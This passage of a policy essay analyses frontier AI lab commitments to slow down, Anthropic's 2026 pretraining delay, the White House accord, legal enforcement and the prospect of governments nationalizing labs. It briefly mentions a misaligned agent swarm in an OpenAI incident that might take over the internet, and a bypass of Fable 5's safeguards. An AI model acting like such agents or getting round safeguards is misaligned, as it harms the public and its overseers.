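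Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had never made such a strict commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change by an Anthropic insider, points out that the policy always had language allowing the company to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A reader replied in the discussion that an earlier statement of the idea had promised delays "if needed", and that it would be strange to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". The insider is right about the text, but also concedes that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise. Anthropic's reputation benefited from that impression, so withdrawing the commitments still does it some harm, even though the policy allowed it.

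### Clauses that depend on rivals

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still promises to slow down if necessary in one situation, which it calls "Anthropic in the lead". This applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and would "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic has also promised to follow its recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

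OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, adds that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also "still keep safeguards at a level more protective". The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework likewise made the company's adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

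A careless rival can therefore lead OpenAI or Google to loosen its standards, although OpenAI's conditions should stop two labs from using each other as an excuse to keep cutting safeguards. Anthropic's clause is more relevant to a decisive strategic advantage, because it applies when one lab is clearly ahead with AI that speeds up its own research. At that point a lab would gain most by breaking its promise and would expect the market to last the least time, so concern for its reputation would give it little reason to keep the promise. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. Whether it kept the promise would depend mainly on what its leaders believed.

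### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The normal rate is the fastest rate of progress that Anthropic saw over an extended period before AI contributed much to its research. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

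In an amended prospectus on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of *Financial Times* reporting, adds that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself.

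Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan at this level includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, which AI can search for signs of trouble, and systematic tests of how its models behave. Outsiders must also review any significantly redacted risk report that covers such a model. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are far more demanding. For instance, it recommends that developers be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe, and that internal controls would restrain the chief executive too. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to meeting those recommendations unilaterally.

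### From Amodei's first essay to the White House accord

By then Amodei had been arguing publicly for a slowdown for two months. In his September essay, he wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one in OpenAI's incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

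He proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for pacing, so the leaders of three competing labs were publicly asking for roughly the same thing.

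The Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

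Whether or not the suit succeeds, it shows why it is hard for competitors to slow down together. They would have to discuss how fast each is going and what happens if one cheats, and antitrust law makes such talks risky. An agreement could also hurt customers, who would wait longer for better models. Gan argues for treating an agreement on the pace of research differently from one on prices or output, and notes that US guidance weighs the benefits and harms of joint standard-setting. But Gan does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

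The White House offered a safer forum. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI arm and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave,
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work,
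3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
4. an independent committee of the board.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. On December 3, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

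### What the accord leaves unchanged

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model of three racing labs, it therefore does not change the reward for speed. The hurdle for accepting another month of delay stays at about 8.3%, and labs would speed up, which would cancel part of any safety gain from the audits.

A voluntary promise to slow down would not do much better. If all the labs promised to move at the pace that was best for them as a group, each would gain by speeding up. The table shows what happens if one lab keeps its promise anyway. If no lab slows down, each puts 50% of its computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

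| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, all labs bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab adopts a limit alone, it achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Its rivals slow down only a little.

Gan finds one other way to remove the reward for speed, which is for every lab to publish its research findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would increase a hazard that all labs shared equally. In practice, labs would withhold some findings, and foreign competitors would read the ones they published.

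The model may understate how well promises hold, because its labs cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can react, and pacing can last if each lab sees quickly enough when its rival speeds up. The accord's auditors might supply that information, but the companies do not have to publish the findings, so a rival might learn nothing from the audits.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He said the two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026),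 the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Much of Anthropic's work continued during the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could use the existing Claude models as before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) says the delay covers pretraining, not all research and development. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that smaller internal research projects continued.

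Alongside the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had already moved dozens of others in recent months, mostly from the teams that build and run its models. It will also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model and using it to develop the next one.

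On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The Nasdaq rose only 1.45%, so a general rally explains little of the gain. But 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report, suggests that some buyers saw a bargain because the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The rise is therefore at most weak evidence that investors reward caution.

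### How much the delay costs

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that they are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size.

But delaying the start of one training run may delay later capabilities by less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that such a delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

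In Gan's baseline, a delay that postponed one lab's arrival by the full six weeks would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%, and that lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%. If it postponed arrival by only two or three days, both changes would be a small fraction of a percentage point. The sacrifice and the benefit both grow with the time lost, so Anthropic cannot have given up much of its chance of winning unless the delay really slowed it down.

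### Three readings of the delay

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, where readers disagreed about its meaning. One asked whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. On this commercial reading, the delay did Anthropic little harm and improved its reputation. Anthropic had just listed its shares, safety campaigners were protesting outside its offices, and its newest model held the top score on Epoch AI's index, so it was in a position to wait. But moving more than 100 specialists away from building models is a large sacrifice to make for a better image, which weakens this reading.

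The delay could be strategic. Someone who believed that a lead could be decisive would worry about a spy copying the next model's weights, and would want better security before creating that model. Another reader suggested that Chinese companies were falling behind because American labs had made their models harder to distill, and that theft had therefore become more important to those companies. Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the same essay, he proposes legislation that would slow Anthropic's American competitors as well as Anthropic, and a third reader noted that the six weeks would end at about the time a new Congress took office. However, the delay gives OpenAI and Google a chance to overtake Anthropic, which a lab set on beating everyone would be unlikely to allow.

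The safety explanation is that Amodei means what he says. He thinks that AI can be built safely but that this period is the most dangerous, so a lab that wants to stay near the front should slow down where it can do so without dropping out. A reader illustrated this with invented odds. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when a competitor does, stopping alone is a bad choice, even for someone who thinks a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. A short delay is consistent with both those odds and a wish to win, so the safety explanation is hard to test from the announcement alone.

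Later conduct would separate the readings better:

| What outsiders could observe | Commercial | Strategic | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips meant for the training run | Serve customers or finish existing models | Move to other capability research | Move to alignment and security work |
| January, if the weights are secure but alignment is not good enough | Training starts if a competitor threatens sales | Training starts | The delay continues |
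| The reassigned staff, after the model is finished | Return to products | Stay on security but leave alignment | Stay on both |

The January case is the most useful, especially if a competitor has released a better model by then. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could report on the chips and the staff. Outsiders could judge an extension more easily if they knew which goals the company had set for itself.

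One reader doubted that Amodei would announce a mostly fake pause now, because doing so would sacrifice trust in the company for a very minor gain. The reader made an exception for the endgame, when superintelligence is less than a few months away. If this reasoning about reputation is right, the delay is good evidence that Anthropic keeps its word while the race looks far from over, but much weaker evidence about what it would do near the end.

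### Critics on both sides

Lifland thinks the announcement is a step in the right direction but falls far short. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei proposes blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, but Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power used for AI research.

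Lifland is more enthusiastic about the waiting period. He estimates that if Anthropic applied its 14-day version throughout the takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. A waiting period slows every generation of models, so a short wait can have more effect than a longer delay to a single training run.

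In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei concedes that leading the field to set a good example also speeds it up, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less influence. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence in exchange for safety standards that are still far too low.

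Opponents of slowing down make almost the reverse complaint. The subscribers who sued treat a slowdown as harm to customers. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that would protect it from competition. Others fear that the United States would lose its lead to China if it slowed down. Amodei and Mowshowitz both reply that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips, and has time for reasonable precautions. This reply supports a delay of weeks better than the delay of years that Lifland wants.

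The critics disagree about whether slowing down is good, and their objections also have different implications for whether Anthropic was sincere. Lifland's estimate suggests that the company gave up too little for the delay to reveal much about its motives. If the fears about China are justified, Anthropic gave up something that a lab with strategic motives would have wanted to keep.

### Promises with legal force

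Some of the labs' promises no longer depend on reputation, because the law now requires them. GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially misleading statements about whether they do. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the most serious risks, and can follow an official code of practice to show that they comply.

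The law covers less than the labs have promised. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. The risk assessments in the Frontier Governance Framework cover models OpenAI has deployed to outsiders, but only some of the risks from models it uses internally. Anthropic also deals with California's requirements in a separate document. Companies can therefore keep an ambitious voluntary policy alongside a narrower one that a regulator can enforce. Anthropic's six-week delay, its waiting period and the White House accord all remain voluntary.

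Where the law does apply, a fine can still deter a lab that expects its market to end. Suppose a good name is worth $500 million a quarter, so that a gain of 5 is $2.5 billion. If there is an 80% chance each quarter that the market still matters, the lab's good name is worth only about $1.6 billion, and an expected fine of at least $0.9 billion would be needed to make up the difference. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. That would be just enough, but only if the company was almost certain it would have to pay.

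Legal duties also apply to competitors, so a careful lab loses less ground by obeying. But California's developers may still revise their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification, so they still have the easier way out of a promise, which is to rewrite it. Neither law limits how fast labs can develop AI. Amodei's proposed waiting period would come closer to the common rule in Gan's model than anything now in force. He also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further and companies liable for the harm they cause.

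A fine deters a lab only if the lab expects a government to collect it. A lab that expected to become too powerful to punish would worry less about fines, much as it would worry less about its reputation. Officials might also choose not to enforce the rules if they saw the lab's lead as their country's best advantage over its rivals.

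## Whether a government would take control of a lab

A government that valued a lab's lead enough to overlook broken rules might also decide that the lead was too important to leave to a company. The most complete response would be nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of the company. In soft nationalization, the state gradually gains control through contracts, rules, stakes and pressure, while the company stays in private hands. The American government did a good deal of soft nationalization in 2026 but no full nationalization. Either would weaken a forecast based on a lab's commercial record, because officials would be making some of the lab's decisions.

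### The argument for expecting a takeover

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to expect officials to leave such a technology to a San Francisco startup. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could decide a conflict between great powers.
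2. States do not leave power of that kind in private hands.
3. The American government could take control of the labs.
4. Therefore it will.

The first premise depends on whether a lead in AI can be turned into domination, which is doubtful against a rival with nuclear weapons. But a government could take control of a lab even if the premise is false, as long as officials believe it.

The second premise holds for control but not ownership. Private shareholders own the American companies that build fighter jets and missiles, but the government decides which foreign customers may buy them and the armed forces decide when to use them. Aschenbrenner thought the government's arrangement with labs might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that labs might join more or less voluntarily. His prediction therefore allows for labs keeping their shareholders while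 losing control over what they build and who can use it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A government that could take over a lab might decide the drawbacks were too great, get what it wanted by less drastic means, or notice the danger too late. Aschenbrenner himself expected the US government to recognize the danger suddenly, as it did with the pandemic in early 2020.

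### Two arguments that do not depend on a race

Some people want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with beating a rival. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a few very rich men control a weapon of mass destruction and that the public should take it from them. He regards this as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, without compensating the owners. Many readers had mistaken an October version of the argument for a call to bail out the companies, and one of them told him that France had paid enormous sums for the industries it nationalized in the 1980s.

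In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders argue that the state should take over the companies only if they fail. They doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic can make lasting profits, because a new model loses most of its value within months and competitors give away similar ones. If investors abandoned the companies, Congress could oversee the research teams as it oversees national laboratories, and public bodies could run the data centers like water or electricity utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

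Schneier and Sanders expect the state to take control of a lab when it is nearly worthless, whereas Aschenbrenner expects this when the lab is at its most powerful. Anthropic's stock listing has since made the point of near-worthlessness look more distant for Anthropic. OpenAI is more exposed because it still relies on investors to cover its losses.

Neither argument depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, so a forecaster who dismisses that idea still has to allow for a financial crash or a change in political mood.

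### Staff, and knowledge that nobody has written down

A government that seized a lab's data centers still could not make its researchers work hard. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab, jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that this makes labs much more fragile than steel mills. There is no fixed recipe for a leading model, and much of the relevant knowledge is in the heads of a small number of people. Many of them are already rich, and they can join a rival whenever they like because California has no non-compete agreements.

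In jhallard's invented example, the government first demands an existing model on its own terms and gets it, but the model is out of date within months. The government then demands the newest model, discovers that it refuses some military tasks, and orders a version without the refusals. The lab complies slowly. A few senior researchers leave, their teams reorganize, and investors begin to worry about political risk just as bills for chips fall due. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

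Each step is plausible, but the argument as a whole is a guess, and evidence from Anthropic in 2026 counts against one of the steps. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, yet investors bought its shares in record amounts that November. They may have been reassured that the government had excluded Anthropic from defense work without trying to run it.

jhallard also gives the best reply to the objection. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may break under pressure, but one with 15 executives overseeing largely automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. Governments know how to put pressure on executives. A state could therefore wait until the labs had automated their own staff's bargaining power away.

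In an illustrative model, a lab's value to the state is the share of important decisions the state controls multiplied by the share of the lab's capability that survives.

| Form of control | Decisions controlled | Capability kept | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization | 70% | 95% | 67% |
| Ownership, while the lab depends on its researchers | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Ownership, once research is largely automated | 95% | 90% | 86% |

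While the lab depends on people, state ownership is the better choice only if softer methods give the state less than 60% of the decisions. Once research is automated, that threshold rises to 90%. Automated research could also make a short lead decisive, so a takeover could have fewer drawbacks at about the time it became most tempting.

### Cheaper forms of control

Governments can influence a lab in many ways without buying or seizing it. They can require reports on large training runs, place inspectors inside the company, require government approval for certain customers, restrict particular uses, require security clearances, or decide who gets scarce chips and electricity. Officials can combine these measures and tighten them as they become more worried, which makes full ownership a last resort. This also makes it hard to tell when a government has moved from regulating a company to running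 it.

The Cairo Review expects the US government's control over the labs to grow in stages. The government would first try to find out what the labs are doing, then attach conditions to what they release, and then build their models into its own classified work. It would seriously consider seizing a lab only if those stages failed or a crisis occurred. The review lists four events that could speed up this process: a model with an obviously dangerous new ability, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

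The United States has completed much of the first stage and some of the second. Under an executive order from June 2026, labs can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order creates no licensing system. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. It also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and compared this to a secret regulatory regime.

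The summer's restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 was a visible case of government intervention. According to The Cairo Review, the government believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the concern. Anthropic answered that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, but it suspended access. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers, so it probably stood to lose money by raising the concern.

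Soft control, however, works best on a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government or that the government can easily replace. If one lab were far ahead and refused to cooperate, officials would have fewer alternatives to taking it over.

### What the law allows

American law makes a sudden seizure difficult. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three that June. Congress had considered giving presidents this power five years earlier and rejected the idea. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when he acts against its will.

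The ruling limits the president more than the government as a whole, because Congress could pass a law authorizing a takeover. The US government has taken over railways and telephones in wartime. The Cairo Review notes that a recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently determined government would rewrite any law that stood in its way.

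Court rulings also take time. Truman's government held the steel mills for about eight weeks, and eight weeks is a large part of the lead that American labs now have over Chinese ones. A court order to return a model's weights would also achieve less than an order to return a steel mill, because officials could already have copied the weights.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price, when it takes private property, so Ackerman's proposal to pay nothing would probably fail in court. Anthropic was worth around $1 trillion in late November, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. That price is less of an obstacle for a government that believes a decisive lead is possible, since it could borrow the money and would own a very valuable company afterward.

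The Defense Production Act is also less powerful than Ackerman suggests. The 1950 law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The main remaining powers let the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', allocate scarce materials, and support production with loans and purchases, but none of them transfers ownership of a company.

The act might still help the government dictate what a lab supplies. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to change Anthropic's terms of service, according to jhallard. Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on military use were part of its regular terms and that a Claude without them was a different product. The Pentagon could have answered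 that it wanted the same model with fewer conditions. The two sides never tested these arguments, because the Pentagon chose another law.

### Innovation and concentrated power

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of public ownership, including small stakes. He argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, and that officials who owned part of the industry would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and their choices would be political. He would rather address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

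Schneier and Sanders reply that American public research has produced major advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. But their plan would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objected leave. The government could then lose the people it most needed, at least while private labs were still hiring.

Some people would see slower progress as a benefit. In Gan's race model, a higher threshold for accepting delay means a faster race, and three labs face a threshold of about 8.3% a month. If a government merged them into one project with no foreign competitor, the threshold would fall to 0.25%. But two equal national projects competing for the same prize would face a threshold of 5%, or about 7.5% if the prize were 30 times what the loser keeps instead of 3 times. A takeover motivated by fear of a rival state could therefore end the race between domestic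 labs but lose most of the safety benefit, because the race with that state would continue.

The most serious objection to a takeover is that it would concentrate power. A government that owned the best models could use them for surveillance or war without a company's permission. Several readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay raised this objection, and one expected the current administration to use public AI for authoritarian control. Ackerman's proposal has the same problem. He objects to AI companies becoming part of the security state, but he would give their technology to that state.

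Supporters of government control can reply that power is already concentrated in people voters cannot remove, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders, whereas voters can remove a president. How much that difference matters depends on how well elections, courts and legislatures would restrain a government that controlled frontier AI. Private ownership at least means that the government and the lab must both agree before anyone uses a model for repression, and the two disagreed in 2026.

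### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A lab can deal with a government as a seller, a contractor or a rival power. A seller sets its own terms and may turn a customer away, while a contractor works to the customer's requirements. A lab acts as a rival power when it claims the right to make a decision that the state regards as its own.

Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed some of its terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

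Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

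The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing procedures. Instead, it used a rarely invoked security law to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), that label more typically applies to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

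Losing the $200 million contract mattered little, since that was about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The wider measures were far more dangerous. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how President Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing power and are all defense contractors, so a strictly enforced ban could have closed the company without the government owning any shares in it.

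Two courts reached different conclusions, partly because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) distinguished the designation in that case from the one it was fighting in California. The judge in California blocked that designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August, calling the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

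The appeals court was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the military's need for "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of its supplier were enough to justify the label. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them calling the model a "black box". The same two judges upheld the designation on September 25, and the third dissented.

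On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

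Anthropic behaved as a seller throughout. It refused two uses of its product, accepted the loss of a customer and went to court. The Pentagon treated it as a rival power, because a supplier that can veto military uses has a say in decisions the armed forces consider their own.

The dispute gives mixed support to the argument for a takeover. The Pentagon did insist on control over use, as the second premise predicts. But it then excluded Anthropic, which it would hardly have done if it had thought Claude alone would decide a war. Excluding the company made sense because other labs could supply similar models. Yet by June, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review, the NSA, itself part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Officials seem to have found it harder to do without the company once it had a model that was clearly better at something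 they needed.

### Shares for the state

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had itself been promoting the idea, which Sam Altman first raised with the administration in early 2025. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take half of each company. Anthropic was not in talks about a stake, according to a person familiar with the matter.

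*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had discussed giving away a 5% stake. The stake would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's later target valuation of $1.25 trillion. Kalash suggests that the gift could serve as political insurance against harsh regulation, antitrust cases or a breakup. If OpenAI's owners expected hostile measures to destroy half the company's value, they would break even on a 5% gift that made those measures about 10 percentage points less likely.

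OpenAI was offering the government a stake in return for goodwill that could protect the company. That protection also worries Kalash, because a government that profits from a company may be reluctant to investigate it. Kalash would put any government stake in a separate fund with few or no votes and no special power over what the models can say.

A stake of this size would give the state little formal control, because the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, the founders could outvote a government even if it bought all the ordinary shares. Share ownership is therefore a poor measure of state control, and officials who wanted to direct a lab's research could do so more effectively through a security rule.

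### The pause in cryptography research

The clearest example of such direction became public in December 2026. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

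The NSA asked the companies to stop. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that all three had paused. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, restrict what customers could do, and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

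In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to both their commercial and internal models. The companies did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The next day, Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed.

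The labs behaved much like contractors, although nobody had hired them for this work. They accepted a customer's security rules and argued politely about what the rules should cover. A lab acting as a rival power would have kept the findings for itself, since the ability to read other people's secrets is one of the most useful for gaining dominance.

However, obeying required fairly little sacrifice, because no lab can openly sell the ability to break encryption, and a company that caused a collapse in online security would face enormous lawsuits. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how labs would respond if asked to stop profitable work or AI research itself.

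The pause may also have reduced the country's lead over China. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Two months would be about two-thirds of that lead, although the pause covered only one field and the estimates cover general ability. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the forbidden research and that nobody could keep "a monopoly over math". In the 1990s, the American government tried to control the export of strong encryption and failed. VandeHei, by contrast, thinks the cooperation was sensible because it gave the public an earlier warning to move to safer systems.

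The important point for Aschenbrenner's argument is that the government changed what three leading labs were researching, for weeks and in secret, without a new law, a court order or a purchase of shares.

### State steering in China

China's government could seize a lab more easily than the American government could, but The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less reason to. It already requires companies to register their models, reviews their security and data practices, allocates some computing power, and guides companies through party channels and contracts with state-owned firms. The review calls this "state steering". As part of the same system, the state also takes small stakes in companies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed entity bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

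Seizing the labs outright could damage what Beijing wants from them. The labs depend on ambitious engineers, commercial customers and open research, and official plans strongly emphasize attracting talent and spreading AI through the economy. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the role of private companies. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA.

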